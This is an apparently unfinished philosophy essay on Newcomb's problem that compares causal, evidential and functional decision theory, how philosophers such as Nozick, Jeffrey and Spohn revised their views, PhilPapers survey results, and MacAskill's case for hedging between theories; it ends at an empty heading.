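Suppose a demon will pay $1,000,000 to anyone who sincerely believes, at noon tomorrow, that the rational option is always the one that comes first in the alphabet. A $10 pill produces the belief at 11:55 and wears off at 12:05, too soon for the believer to do herself any harm. A CDT agent takes the pill because it causes the payment. An EDT agent takes it because taking it is good news, and an FDT agent takes it because agents whose decision function selects the pill get rich. If a theory is false whenever it recommends its own replacement, then all three theories are false. The alphabetical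 theory would pass this test, since "keep" comes before "replace" in the alphabet.

The premise must therefore be wrong as it stands. In this case, it doesn't help to weaken the premise so that a theory's failure to recommend itself is only some evidence against it. The demon would give followers of every theory, including the correct one, the same reason to abandon their theory, so their abandoning it is no evidence of which theory is correct.

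A theory also cannot support a rival by recommending belief in it. Parfit's argument for this applies to CDT and FDT, which give incompatible verdicts about what is rational in Newcomb's problem. If CDT is true, FDT is false, and if CDT is false, a recommendation derived from it gives no reason to think anything true. In either case, CDT's recommendation to become an FDT agent does not support FDT.

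Yudkowsky and Soares can accept all this because they limit their claim to fair problems, where payoffs depend only on what agents do, or would do, in the problem at hand. Their revised premise is that a correct theory recommends itself in such problems. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor fills the box for anyone it expects to take only that box, whatever theory they follow. The demon is not a counterexample to the revised premise, because it rewards people for how they decide, whatever they then do.

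But causal decision theorists have no reason to accept the revised premise in the one case where it matters. As Schwarz notes, they will say the standard Newcomb problem isn't fair either, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can no longer control. He knows of no neutral definition of fairness on which FDT always wins. Causal decision theorists can also appeal to their own principle that it is never rational to do what is certain to make things worse. FDT violates this principle whenever an agent following it leaves $1,000 in plain sight or refuses a blackmailer whose program is already running. CDT satisfies the principle but fails to recommend itself. Someone who finds both principles attractive has to give one up, and she can't decide which from the size of the one-boxers' winnings.

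### Decision theory as commitment theory

In *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, Elias Schmied proposes keeping the practical advice of FDT and the updateless theories but dropping their claim about rationality. People first worked out many of these theories on the web forum LessWrong. For Schmied, decision theory is about which choices are rational, and commitment theory is about when to hold one's future self to an irrational choice. He invites the reader to make a "great commitment" to do, from now on, whatever it would have been good to commit to in advance.

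One of his illustrations is Parfit's hitchhiker. A driver finds someone dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if she believes he will pay her $1,000 on arrival. In the version Yudkowsky and Soares use, she can tell whether he is lying with 99% accuracy, and dying would be as bad for him as losing $1,000,000. Someone who will pay can expect to lose 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, while someone who won't can expect to lose $990,000. A CDT agent would keep the money once he reached the city, so the driver will probably leave him in the desert. Schmied's commitment theorist agrees that paying is irrational but pays anyway, out of something like loyalty to his past self. Like Kate, he knows what his theory recommends and does otherwise.

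A harder case is Schmied's version of Bomb, a problem MacAskill devised as an objection to FDT. The last person in the universe must take one of two transparent boxes. The right-hand box will cover her living room in glitter, which will take hours to clean up. The left-hand box contains a live bomb, which will burn her to death if she takes it. Omega, now long dead, put the bomb there only because it predicted that she would choose the right-hand box on seeing it. Omega is wrong about this once in a trillion trillion cases. Judged beforehand, a policy of taking the left-hand box almost certainly avoids the cleaning at a tiny risk of death, so it is the better policy unless burning to death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning. FDT therefore recommends the left-hand box even to someone who can see the bomb.

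Many people find it absurd to call that choice rational, but a commitment theorist doesn't have to. She can say that the choice is terrible and that she was extraordinarily unlucky, but that she is keeping to a policy she had good reason to adopt. Schmied says that whether anyone could go through with it is an empirical question.

Schmied overstates his case when he calls the great commitment tautologically good. Committing now to act on what would have been good commitments in the past includes one-boxing for predictors who made their guesses long ago. By CDT's standard, each such clause costs $1,000 and gains nothing. Schmied replies that this hardly matters to human beings, because nobody has been modelling them closely enough to tell the difference. That may well be true, but it only makes the commitment a good bet for people in ordinary circumstances, not a tautologically good one. The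 commitment's scope is also unclear. One reader wondered whether he had just bound himself to demand $9 out of every $10. Schmied says that research in commitment theory would consist of working out such details.

Wei Dai objected that the proposal gives up the word "rational" too early, before anyone has ruled out a theory on which people should always do what is rational. Another reader was happy to give it up. He thought Newcomb's problem shows that the rational algorithm to choose doesn't always produce the rational act, much as the best moral rules sometimes require an act that isn't the best. Schmied himself sides with FDT's supporters. He believes that the apparently irrational act is correct, and that defending this claim requires metaphysics, for example about whether a person is identical with her algorithm. He offers commitment theory as common ground for people who don't accept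 this view.

### Believing a theory because belief pays

A commitment theorist can know why she acts as she does without undermining her commitment, but the same kind of knowledge is a problem for someone who has to change her beliefs. Suppose a causal decision theorist has a week before a predictor studies her. She can't edit her brain the way a program edits its code, and she knows her resolutions tend to fail, so she hires a hypnotist to make her believe FDT. By the earlier figures, she should be willing to pay him up to $979,000.

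The hypnotist also has to make the causal decision theorist forget the appointment. Parfit describes a similar case, in which a man learns that he is fatally ill and pays a hypnotist to convince him that he is healthy. If the man remembered paying, he would know that the belief was false. With no memory of the bargain, the causal decision theorist finds the arguments for FDT compelling and believes that they changed her mind. She thinks her former view was confused, and she takes one box without misgivings.

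Her criterion and her procedure have both changed, as they do in philosophical revision. But she used her old theory to judge the change, as in self-modification, and she judged it by the money involved. This is the first difference between her and someone who changes her mind in the ordinary way. She would have come to believe FDT even if the arguments for it had been bad. If the demon had been in town that week, she, an EDT agent and an FDT agent would all have bought a belief in the alphabetical theory. They would then have agreed about decision theory for a reason unrelated to whether they were right.

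The second difference appears if she finds the hypnotist's receipt. She learns that she would now believe FDT whether or not it was true, so she can no longer trust it just because it seems obvious to her. She has to go back to the arguments. If they persuade her on a fresh reading, her belief now rests on them, and she is in much the same position as anyone else they persuaded. If she finds that the hypnosis was her only basis for the belief, she should drop it.

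This test may be unreliable, because the hypnotist may have altered her sense of which arguments are good. If he has, rereading them will persuade her again. He may even have given her the premise that a true theory recommends itself. She would then take the receipt as confirmation of her new belief, since it shows that CDT advised her to abandon CDT. This would be a mistake even by her new standards. She now thinks that CDT is false, so she can't treat its advice as evidence about what is rational. To pass a reliable test, the belief would have to survive examination by judgements that the hypnotist left unchanged, and she may have no way of telling which those are.

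She also wouldn't have wanted it to be easy to go back to CDT. Suppose she finds the receipt after the predictor has filled the box, and goes back to CDT. She takes both boxes and leaves with $1,001,000 if the predictor didn't foresee this, but only $1,000 if it did, because it will have left the opaque box empty. A causal decision theorist who is buying a new belief should therefore pay extra for one that she would keep even after discovering where it came from.

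Her later behaviour may not reveal how she acquired her belief either. Son-of-CDT two-boxes against predictors who used the old code, which shows where it came from. By the standard of her old theory, the ideal belief would have a similar exception for predictions made before the hypnosis, but it is hard to imagine a person sincerely believing that what is rational depends on when she was hypnotised. If the hypnotist can install only plain FDT, she will one-box against every predictor, as would someone who came to FDT through argument.

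She could also do without a hypnotist by reading only books by one-boxers, spending her evenings with them, and avoiding anyone who might talk her out of one-boxing. She would then consider each argument using ordinary reasoning, though she had chosen the arguments for their conclusions. She could remember this and still keep the belief, because her motive for reading an argument doesn't make the argument unsound, but it does give her a reason to read the books she avoided.

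## Philosophers who changed their minds about Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick, Richard Jeffrey and Wolfgang Spohn all wrote early work on Newcomb's problem and later changed their positions in print. They did so because of a troublesome case, a gap in an argument or, for Spohn, a growing dislike of an answer he had accepted for years, and not because a predictor would reward them for changing.

### Nozick and the amount in the transparent box

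*What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) lists three discussions of Newcomb's problem by Nozick, from 1969, 1974 and 1993. In 1969 he reported that almost everyone he asked found the right choice obvious, but that they split about evenly on which choice it was. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) describes him as a lukewarm two-boxer at first, even though the decision theorists Maya Bar-Hillel and Avishai Margalit urged him to "join the millionaires' club".

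Nozick's *Decisions of Principle, Principles of Decision* (1991) presented the material that became the first two chapters of his book *The Nature of Rationality*. By then he was struck by how people's choices depend on the amount in the transparent box. Many firm two-boxers would leave it behind if it held $1, and many firm one-boxers would take it as well if it held $900,000. CDT can't explain the first choice, because taking the transparent box still adds a dollar. EDT can't explain the second, because with a 99% accurate predictor it favours one-boxing until the transparent box holds $980,000.

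Nozick concluded that hardly anyone trusts either argument completely. He then went further and held that both principles are legitimate, so that the value of an act A is a weighted sum:

value of A = w₁ × (causal expected utility of A) + w₂ × (evidential expected utility of A).

He added a third term for what an act symbolises, which I leave out here. Suppose the two weights add up to 1 and the transparent box holds T dollars. One-boxing is then better whenever the evidential weight, w₂, times $980,000 is more than T. That requires an evidential weight above 1 in 980 when T is the usual $1,000, and above about 92% when T is $900,000. Someone who weights the two equally should switch to two-boxing once T exceeds $490,000.

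The weights measure how much each kind of reason counts, rather than how likely each theory is to be true. The resulting view gives fairly clear advice for the usual amounts of money, though Slate calls it unhelpful. Nozick didn't fix the weights, but with those amounts one-boxing wins unless EDT gets almost no weight.

### Jeffrey's search for a theory without causes

Jeffrey's *The Logic of Decision* (1965) gave EDT its standard form. He wanted a theory of choice that never mentions causes. Newcomb's problem persuaded him that one shouldn't always choose the act that would be the best news, so he added a test called ratifiability to the second edition (1983).

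The test distinguishes deciding on an act from performing it. An agent might decide to take one box and then take both by mistake. If the predictor's guess tracks decisions, an agent that has decided on one box should think the opaque box 99% likely to be full, whatever it then does. Taking both boxes is then worth $991,000 and taking one is worth $990,000. The decision fails the test because an agent that has made it would do better not to carry it out. A decision to take both boxes passes. It makes the opaque box 99% likely to be empty, so taking both is worth $11,000 and taking one is worth $10,000. The test let Jeffrey recommend taking both boxes without mentioning causes.

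Bas van Fraassen found a gap in Jeffrey's ratifiability test. If the predictor also foresees slips, an agent that decides on one box but takes both by accident should expect the opaque box to be empty. The decision to take one box then passes the test, although the slip still has no effect on what is in the box. Jeffrey came to see ratifiability as problematic. James Joyce, in *Are Newcomb problems really decisions?* (2006), thinks that Jeffrey's worries were not compelling, but he also argues that valid arguments from ratifiability tacitly presuppose CDT. If so, the test could never have given Jeffrey what he wanted from it.

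In later work Jeffrey argued that Newcomb problems are not decisions at all. An agent might start out thinking it is equally likely to take one box or two, and therefore that the opaque box is 50% likely to be full. If it still believes in the 99% correlation as it makes up its mind to take one box, its probability for a full box must rise from 50% to 99%, even though its deliberation can't have put any money in the box. According to Jeffrey, such an agent is finding out what it was already set to do rather than choosing.

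Joyce replies that an agent making up its mind creates new evidence about what it will do, and that this evidence can outweigh any correlation it believed in beforehand. The agent can therefore regard itself as choosing freely, and Newcomb's problem is again a counterexample to EDT. I find this reply convincing as a defence of the claim that there is a choice to make. But it won't persuade a one-boxer, who sees no reason why making up one's mind should weaken the correlation.

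Jeffrey changed his verdict on Newcomb's problem more than once, but he kept trying to build a decision theory that doesn't rely on causation. Each time he gave up something else to keep that aim, and eventually he gave up the claim that the agent has a decision to make.

### Spohn puts the decision into the causal model

Spohn had defended two-boxing since 1976. One-boxers ask why two-boxers aren't rich if they're so smart, a challenge whose best-known wording is the title of a 1981 paper by David Lewis. The standard answer is that two-boxers can't help it if someone chooses to reward irrationality. In *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, Spohn says this answer long convinced him but came to sound "self-pitying" and "just wrong". He first presented his new position in 2003.

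He argues that causal decision theorists have been using the wrong causal model, because they leave out the agent's own decision. He did not move to evidential decision theory.

The usual model has three variables: what the agent takes, what the predictor guessed, and how much money the agent gets. Arrows run from the act and the guess to the money. No arrow connects the act with the guess, and no arrow leads into the act, because the agent treats it as up to itself. In this model, two-boxing is always worth $1,000 more than one-boxing.

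Spohn adds a variable for the decision, meaning the whole state of mind that ends in an intention to act. A decision can come long before the act, as when someone decides in March where to spend August. It can also have effects besides the act, as when a person's face reveals her intention.

The toxin puzzle shows why this matters. In Spohn's version, a scientist with a brain scanner pays $10,000 to anyone who intends by midnight to drink the toxin at noon the next day. Someone who waits until noon to decide will not drink, because the scan is already over. But a decision before midnight to drink causes both the scanner's reading and the drinking, and $10,000 is worth a few hours of sickness, so by CDT's own standard she should decide to drink. Spohn counts this as a real decision only if she rules out reconsidering it, and having done so, she drinks at noon.

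In Newcomb's problem, everything depends on where the decision goes in the model. Eells supposed that some earlier factor causes both the prediction and the agent's state of mind, which is why his self-aware agent takes both boxes. Spohn supposes instead that the decision is itself what the predictor picks up on:

| | What causes the prediction | What CDT recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Usual model | Unspecified, but not the act | Two boxes |
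| Eells's model | An earlier factor that also shapes the decision | Two boxes |
| Spohn's model | The decision, which also causes the act | One box |

With a 99% accurate predictor, deciding on one box now causes an expected $990,000 and deciding on two causes $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but Spohn doesn't think evidence matters in general. In his version of the smoking lesion, where a gene causes the cancer, he agrees with other causal theorists that one may as well smoke. If the desire to smoke itself caused cancer by some route other than smoking, a rational person would do without the desire, and so wouldn't smoke.

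Most of Spohn's paper explains how to reduce this fuller model to an ordinary one that leaves the decision out. Removing a common cause from the graph leaves its two effects correlated, so the smaller graph needs an arrow between them. The arrow would naturally run from the earlier event to the later one, here from the prediction to the act. But CDT cuts every arrow that leads into the act, so the correlation would disappear. Spohn therefore draws the arrow from the act to the prediction. It runs backwards in time, but he says it only marks the place of the missing common cause. He defends this by considering a side effect that comes after the act. CDT would keep the arrow from the act to that effect, and he thinks the date of a side effect shouldn't affect what is rational.

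A two-boxer can object here. Once the agent has decided on one box, taking both would still bring in another $1,000, which is why Jeffrey's test rejected the decision to take one. Jeffrey and Spohn both distinguish the decision from the act, but they get opposite results. Jeffrey holds the decision fixed and compares acts, whereas Spohn compares decisions and lets the act follow. Spohn's comparison is right only if the agent has nothing left to choose after deciding.

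Spohn himself points to a different possible weakness in his account, and insists that it is the only one. In the usual story, the agent first hears of the game when the boxes are already in front of it, so it seems to decide too late to cause the prediction. Spohn answers that the agent may have been committed to one-boxing all along, simply by being rational, and that deliberating only reveals this commitment. Similarly, people who have never thought about whether there are polar bears in Africa have still long had a settled opinion on the question.

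### How an argument can move someone

These philosophers revised their views by a method usually called *reflective equilibrium*, and none of them asked what would happen if he believed something else. The term comes from John Rawls, though Nelson Goodman had described the method earlier in connection with logic. One starts with judgements about particular cases and general principles that seem plausible. Where they conflict, one gives up whichever is less credible, and continues until everything fits together. A theory under challenge has no special status in this process, so what CDT implies about a case has only as much weight as the principles behind CDT have gained from support elsewhere.

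The dominance argument for two-boxing shows how this works. It relies on the principle that one should take an option if it is better than the alternative however things stand. A student would rather spend tonight at the cinema than studying, whether she passes or fails tomorrow's exam, so the principle implies that she shouldn't study, which nobody accepts. The principle could be restricted to cases where the options don't *affect* how things stand, or to cases where they aren't *evidence* of how things stand. Either restriction excludes the exam case, because studying is both a cause and a sign of passing.

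The causal restriction and its alternative give different verdicts in the smoking lesion case, where smoking would indicate a lesion that the smoker can't affect. Someone confident that the smoker may smoke has a reason to prefer the causal restriction, which supports two-boxing, CDT's verdict on Newcomb's problem. She has reached that verdict from a judgement about smoking, without assuming CDT.

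The greater wealth of one-boxers pulls the other way, and Spohn's case shows that an argument can gain force without anyone adding to it. He had known this one for decades. What changed was how good the standard reply sounded to him. He then had a judgement he could no longer dismiss and a causal principle he wasn't willing to give up, so he looked for a third thing to change and found the model. (The complaint that CDT doesn't recommend itself can enter in the same way, as a principle that may or may not survive.)

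In 2007 the philosopher Andy Egan challenged CDT in another way. In his best-known case, Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. He would like to live in a world without them, but he would much rather live with them than die. He thinks he is very probably not a psychopath, but he also thinks only a psychopath would press such a button.

Suppose leaving the button alone has a value of 0, pressing it as a non-psychopath has a value of 10, and pressing it as a psychopath has a value of −90. If p is Paul's probability that he is a psychopath, pressing is worth 10(1 − p) − 90p = 10 − 100p. Pressing doesn't make anyone a psychopath, so CDT uses the probability he has before he acts. If that probability is 1%, pressing is worth 9 and, according to CDT, he should press. But suppose that learning he had pressed the button would make him 95% sure that he was a psychopath. At that probability,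 pressing is worth −85. Many people judge that he should leave the button alone.

Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, reply that Paul has stopped deliberating too soon. As he becomes inclined to press, he should grow more suspicious of himself. Once p passes 10%, CDT favours leaving the button alone, so he becomes less inclined to press and p falls. He settles at 10%, where the two options are worth the same. This is an improvement, since CDT no longer recommends pressing. But it doesn't recommend against pressing either, so anyone who thinks pressing would clearly be a mistake still has a counterexample.

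The judgement that Paul shouldn't press the button agrees with EDT but doesn't seem to depend on it. Many people who share it also think that the smoker with the lesion may smoke, which is inconsistent with EDT on its standard reading, so they can't be deriving both judgements from EDT. Egan didn't take his cases to support EDT either. Someone who finds them convincing has a reason to abandon CDT but no theory to replace it with.

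This method can justify a revision without circularity, but it doesn't guarantee that everyone will make the same one. One person may restrict CDT because she finds it incredible that Paul should be free to press. Another may find the causal principle so compelling that she comes to accept the result. Both end up with coherent views, and neither can point to a mistake in the other's reasoning.

### What a conversion leaves behind

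A complete revision is supposed to remove every influence of the old theory. To test this, imagine a philosopher who has always defended two-boxing. On Monday a predictor studies her and fills the boxes. On Wednesday an argument converts her to EDT, and on Friday she chooses whether to take one box or both.

A CDT agent that rewrote itself on Wednesday would take both boxes, because the rewrite came too late to affect Monday's prediction. The philosopher has no reason to treat Wednesday as a cutoff. She asks how likely the box is to be full, given that she takes it alone. If she thinks the predictor is 99% accurate even about people who are going to change their minds, she compares an expected $990,000 from one box with $11,000 from both and takes one, as would someone who had believed EDT all her life.

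The predictor may not have foreseen the conversion, though. Suppose that with probability f she foresaw everything, including Friday's choice, and that otherwise she took the philosopher for a two-boxer and left the box empty. One-boxing is then worth f × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth $1,000, so the philosopher should take one box if f is above 1 in 1,000. If the philosopher is certain that the predictor missed the conversion, she should take both boxes. So should a convert to FDT, because the prediction then doesn't depend on what her present decision function returns. A lifelong one-boxer who learns that the predictor mistook her for someone else should also take both. The convert's past matters to her choice only as evidence of what the predictor knew.

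Her past can affect her winnings much more. In the next table, the predictor is wrong only about people whose change went unnoticed, and those people don't know that it did.

| Agent on Friday | Did the predictor foresee Wednesday's change? | Choice | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifelong believer in EDT | There was none | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Convert from CDT to EDT | Yes | One box | $1,000,000 |
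| Convert from CDT to EDT | No | One box | $0 |
| CDT agent that rewrote itself | Yes | Two boxes | $1,000 |
| Convert from EDT to CDT | No | Two boxes | $1,001,000 |

A *verdict* depends on origins if two agents with the same preferences and information should choose differently because they started from different theories. A *payoff* depends on origins if the same choice earns them different amounts. The self-modified agent's verdict depends on its origins, since it takes both boxes even though it knows that the predictor foresaw everything. For the convert to EDT, only the payoff depends on origins. She may find the box empty, but anyone with her evidence who believed EDT would have made the same choice.

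The payoffs also don't show who is right. The person who does best in the table is a one-boxer who switched to two-boxing after the prediction was made but before she chose. The person who does worst would have been $1,000 better off if she had never read the argument that changed her mind.

A convert to Spohn's view is in a different position, because on his theory it matters whether the decision came early enough to influence the prediction. Spohn says he was an "ardent two-boxer" for many years. Suppose a predictor had studied him in 1990 and he came to her boxes after changing his mind. She would have found a settled commitment to two-boxing, and his new decision couldn't have caused her prediction. By the reasoning he applies to someone who decides about the toxin only at noon, he should take both boxes, even if the predictor foresaw his conversion. Spohn doesn't discuss such a case.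 He might answer that he had a deeper commitment to one-boxing all along, but then it is hard to explain why he defended two-boxing in print for so many years. Without such a commitment, his theory implies that a lifelong one-boxer and a recent convert should choose differently when facing the same prediction, much as Son-of-CDT's rule does.

So revision removes verdicts that depend on the starting point only when the new theory doesn't allow them. The starting point can also influence which theory someone arrives at. Jeffrey, who began with a theory that made no use of causes, ended by denying that the agent faces a decision. Spohn's theory included causes from the start, and he ended by redrawing the causal graph. Either might have reached a different view if he had started with the other's commitments.

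### What surveys show about agreement

If argument alone brought people to the same theory, one might expect philosophers to move towards agreement about Newcomb's problem. The best evidence comes from two surveys by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical work. The 2009 survey had 3,226 respondents, including students and amateurs, but Bourget and Chalmers (2014) based their main results on 931 philosophers from 99 leading departments. For the 2020 survey, they invited 7,685 philosophers from around the world who publish in English, and 1,785 completed it. *The 2020 PhilPapers Survey* also reports results for 648 philosophers from departments chosen to resemble those of 2009.

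| Group | Number | One box | Two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, all respondents in the main group | 931 | 21% | 31% |
| 2020, similar departments, all respondents | 648 | about 20% | about 31% |
| 2020, similar departments, those who knew the problem and answered | 470 | 28% | 43% |
| 2020, worldwide, those who knew the problem and answered | 1,071 | 31% | 39% |
| 2020, worldwide, decision theorists among these | 48 | 21% | 73% |

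I calculated the figures in the second row from those in the third to make them comparable with 2009. The remaining respondents were undecided, gave another answer or, in the first two rows, didn't know the problem well enough or skipped it. On this comparison, almost nothing changed in eleven years. The worldwide figures look closer to an even split, but they come from a broader group, so they aren't evidence that anyone changed their mind.

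A stable total doesn't show that individuals kept their views, since it would look the same if equal numbers of one-boxers and two-boxers had switched sides. Departments also hire people and lose others to retirement, so comparing totals can't separate changes of mind from changes of staff. To find out how often argument changes philosophers' minds, and in which direction, one would have to follow the same people and ask why they changed. Those who answer such surveys may also differ from those who don't, and only about a quarter of those invited in 2020 completed the survey.

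Specialists agree much more than other philosophers do, and they favour two boxes by more than three to one. Only 48 of them were surveyed, so the 73% could easily be off by a dozen percentage points, but the gap is too large to be due to sampling error. According to Slate, when Martin Gardner described the problem in his *Scientific American* column in 1973, his mail favoured one box by 5 to 2. Studying the arguments may lead people to two-box, or people who find CDT attractive may be more likely to become decision theorists, or they may learn it from teachers who accept it. We can't tell from the surveys which explanation is right, and Spohn switched from two boxes to one after studying the arguments for as long as almost anyone.

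This doesn't show that idealised reasoners, who never make mistakes and have unlimited time, would disagree. Human philosophers get tired, defend what they have published, and can keep only a few cases in mind at once. Fifty years is also not very long to search, so there may be a decisive argument that nobody has found.

The two sides agree about the arithmetic and about what causes what, and their leading members know each other's arguments well. Calculating faster and making fewer slips therefore wouldn't resolve their disagreement. They differ over how much weight to give competing judgements, such as that one should never turn down a sure $1,000 and that a rational way of choosing shouldn't leave people predictably poorer. Two idealised reasoners could both be consistent and still weigh these judgements differently. They would be bound to agree only if something besides consistency settled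 the weights, such as a fact about which judgement is correct that both could recognise.

New observations are unlikely to help settle the dispute, either. In many long scientific disputes, the two sides expected different results from some experiment, and running it persuaded most people. But both sides of Newcomb's problem have agreed since 1969 that if someone built the predictor and played the game with ten thousand people, the one-boxers would leave with millions and the two-boxers with thousands.

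## An agent unsure which decision theory is right

Experts still disagree about Newcomb's problem after fifty years, so an agent who studies their arguments has some reason not to be certain of either side. She may have a *credence* in each theory, or degree of confidence that it is correct. An argument can raise her credence in EDT from 5% to 15% without persuading her that EDT is correct. Should the argument also change what she does?

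### Averaging over theories

MacAskill (2016), in *Smokers, psychos, and decision-theoretic uncertainty*, proposes that an agent should take uncertainty about decision theory into account, just as it does uncertainty about the world. It works out what each act is worth according to each theory, multiplies that by its credence in the theory, and adds up the results:

value of A = P(EDT) × (evidential expected value of A) + P(CDT) × (causal expected value of A).

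Let c be the agent's credence in EDT, and suppose that the rest of its credence goes to CDT. With the usual boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, the comparison is:

| Theory | Credence | One-boxing compared with two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| EDT | c | $979,000 better |
| CDT | 1 − c | $1,000 worse |

Overall, one-boxing is better by 979,000c − 1,000(1 − c) = 980,000c − 1,000 dollars. This is positive if c is above 1 in 980, or about 0.1%. An agent that is 99.8% sure of CDT should therefore take one box.

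An argument that raises c, the agent's credence in EDT, from 0.05% to 0.2% changes its choice, although it still thinks EDT is almost certainly false. Further arguments that raise c to 99% do not change its choice in this problem. The decision theorists who favoured two boxes in the 2020 PhilPapers survey would take one box if they chose by this rule, unless they were more than 99.9% sure of CDT.

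The sum has the same form as Nozick's, with credences in place of his weights. In *Meta Decision Theory and Newcomb's Problem*, a post about his paper, MacAskill explains that Nozick's view is a rival to CDT and EDT, whereas his own is a rule for agents unsure whether CDT or EDT is right. A good new argument for CDT should therefore reduce an agent's credence in EDT.

### Reasons to hedge

An agent hedges when it accepts a small loss by the theory it thinks more likely to avoid a large loss by another. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues support hedging with a Newcomb problem in which the transparent box is empty. By CDT, taking one box is then exactly as good as taking both, while by EDT it is better by $980,000. Even someone 90% sure of CDT seems to have every reason to take one box. But they could make the same choice by following CDT and using EDT only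 to break ties, which isn't hedging.

In another of their examples, the boxes hold doses of a cure, and each dose saves a life. The transparent box holds one dose, and the opaque box holds ten if the predictor expected one-boxing. A book from the year 10,000 proves which decision theory is correct, and it costs $5 to read. A follower of either theory would have no use for it, since she already knows what her theory recommends. Without the book, an agent that divides its credence equally between the two theories would take one box. With the book, it has a 50% chance of learning that CDT is correct and that it should take the extra dose, so by the averaging rule the book is worth half a life, and it would seem reckless not to spend the $5.

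The argument that bears most directly on hedging concerns stakes. MacAskill compares two cases with a million doses of the cure:

- In one, the transparent box holds a stick of gum, and the opaque box holds the million doses if the predictor expected one-boxing.
- In the other, the transparent box holds a million doses, and the opaque box holds another million and a stick of gum if the predictor expected one-boxing.

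He thinks people should take one box in the first case and both in the second. If the predictor is never wrong, EDT recommends one box in both cases and CDT recommends two in both, so neither theory alone gives both of his answers. An agent that hedges between the theories does give both, because the gap in expected value between the options is far larger under EDT in the first case and far larger under CDT in the second.

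A commenter on MacAskill's post replied that people may just doubt that the predictor is perfect. This explains the second case well, since at 99% accuracy EDT recommends taking both boxes, by a margin of about 20,000 lives. If the gum is replaced with 10,000 more doses, the explanation is harder to defend but still possible, because EDT would recommend both boxes if the predictor were less than about 99.5% accurate. In the first case, CDT would recommend one box given a slight suspicion that the choice affects the contents. MacAskill and colleagues also report an experiment in which people were more likely to take one box when more was at stake according to EDT, but those people may have had the same doubts.

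Hedging can also explain two judgements that are hard to combine under a single theory: that a smoker with a lesion may smoke, and that Paul shouldn't press the button that kills all psychopaths. On the figures used earlier, pressing is worth 9 by CDT and −85 by EDT, so an agent should not press if c is above about 9.6%. Suppose smoking is worth 1, cancer is worth −100, and smoking is evidence of a five-percentage-point higher chance of cancer. Smoking is then worth 1 by CDT and −4 by EDT, so the agent should give it up only if c is above 20%. Someone with 15% credence in EDT would therefore smoke but not press the button. If the lesion caused an illness ten times as bad, the threshold for giving up smoking would fall to 2%, and she should stop.

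MacAskill thinks this approach strengthens the case for CDT. The usual Newcomb problem has 979 times as much at stake for EDT as for CDT, so an inclination to take one box may reflect only a small credence in EDT. A fairer test would have a predictor who is never wrong, $10 in the transparent box and a possible $20 in the opaque one. One-boxing is then $10 better by EDT and $10 worse by CDT. A person who takes one box in the usual problem but both in this one may think CDT is more likely to be right.

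In *Does mite make right?*, Hedden (2016) argues that the search for a theory of choice under normative uncertainty (uncertainty about how one ought to act) is doomed to fail. He points out that some facts about the world may be impossible to find out, and that blameless ignorance of them is an excuse. But facts about what one ought to do are accessible in principle, and ignorance of them is arguably no excuse. Hedden could say that, if CDT is correct, an agent who leaves $1,000 behind because of a 1% credence in EDT has made a mistake.

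Someone who has to choose a box today isn't helped by a fact that is merely accessible in principle. MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, defend averaging over normative theories whenever it is possible. In ethics, a defender of hedging can say that an act was morally wrong but rational given the agent's uncertainty. MacAskill and colleagues concede that this answer seems unavailable in decision theory, because CDT and EDT are already theories of what is rational. They leave open the sense in which an unsure agent ought to hedge.

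### Comparing the stakes

The 1 in 980 threshold depends on the assumption that a dollar of expected value under EDT counts as much as a dollar under CDT. Comparisons like this are hard in ethics. Someone deciding whether to kill one person to save five may divide her credence between a theory that counts consequences and one that forbids killing. Neither theory includes a way to compare the wrongness of the killing with the value of the lives saved.

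MacAskill and colleagues think the problem is much easier for decision theories. EDT and CDT use different probabilities, but neither specifies how much an agent should value money or lives, so the agent can use the same values in both calculations. If those values have to be inferred from the agent's preferences, the two theories can still share a scale, because they agree whenever the agent supposes only something bound to be true.

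This may seem to favour EDT unfairly, as a comparison of two versions of utilitarianism suggests. One aims for the highest total welfare and the other for the highest average. Suppose a unit of welfare has the same value on both views in a world with one person. In a world with a billion people, giving everyone one more unit will then be a billion times as valuable on the total view as on the average view, so anyone who hedges between them will nearly always follow the total view.

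MacAskill and colleagues reply that sharing values doesn't always help EDT. In one of their examples, the transparent box holds $10,000 for a charity and the opaque box holds $20,000 or nothing. One-boxing is $9,600 better by EDT and $10,000 worse by CDT. The agent also has an evil twin who makes exactly the same choices in a game with half the stakes, and gives his winnings to an organisation that undoes the charity's work dollar for dollar. The twin reduces one-boxing's advantage under EDT to $4,800 but doesn't change CDT's figure. The agent now needs about 68% credence in EDT to take one box, compared with 51% without the twin.

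The shared scale could be somewhat wrong without affecting the usual problem much. If EDT's dollars counted for a tenth as much, the threshold would rise to about 1%. But a critic could insist that each theory's recommendation should count equally in every problem, however much money is at stake. The threshold would then be 50%, and the agent would follow the theory it thought more likely. The shared scale seems more natural, since both theories are applied to the same dollars.

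### The wager

So far, the agent has considered only its own boxes. MacAskill and colleagues argue that an altruistic agent should also consider other agents who face similar choices, and that it will then usually do what EDT recommends.

In the problem with the cure, one-boxing is worth 0.99 × 10 = 9.9 lives by EDT, and two-boxing is worth 0.01 × 11 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.1 lives. One-boxing is 8.8 lives better by EDT and one life worse by CDT. For an agent with 1% credence in EDT and 99% in CDT, one-boxing has a weighted gain of 0.088 lives and a weighted loss of 0.99, so the agent takes both boxes. The gain by EDT would have to be 11.25 times as large to balance the loss.

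Suppose that N other agents face the same problem, and that the agent's taking one box is evidence that each of them is more likely to do so, by a probability of d. By EDT, one-boxing is now better by

8.8 × (1 + N × d) lives.

Under CDT, the stakes are still only one life, because the agent doesn't affect what the others do. If d is 0.01, the stakes balance when N is 1,025. With a million such agents, the agent should take one box if its credence in EDT is above about 1 in 88,000.

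MacAskill and colleagues think there could easily be enough correlated agents. They cite an estimate that Earth could sustain 10¹⁶ future human lives, and some of those people will probably think about such problems in a similar way. They extend the wager to FDT, which also considers non-causal connections between choices. An agent that cares only about its own winnings can ignore the wager, because the contents of other people's boxes are worth nothing to it.

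### Reversing the wager

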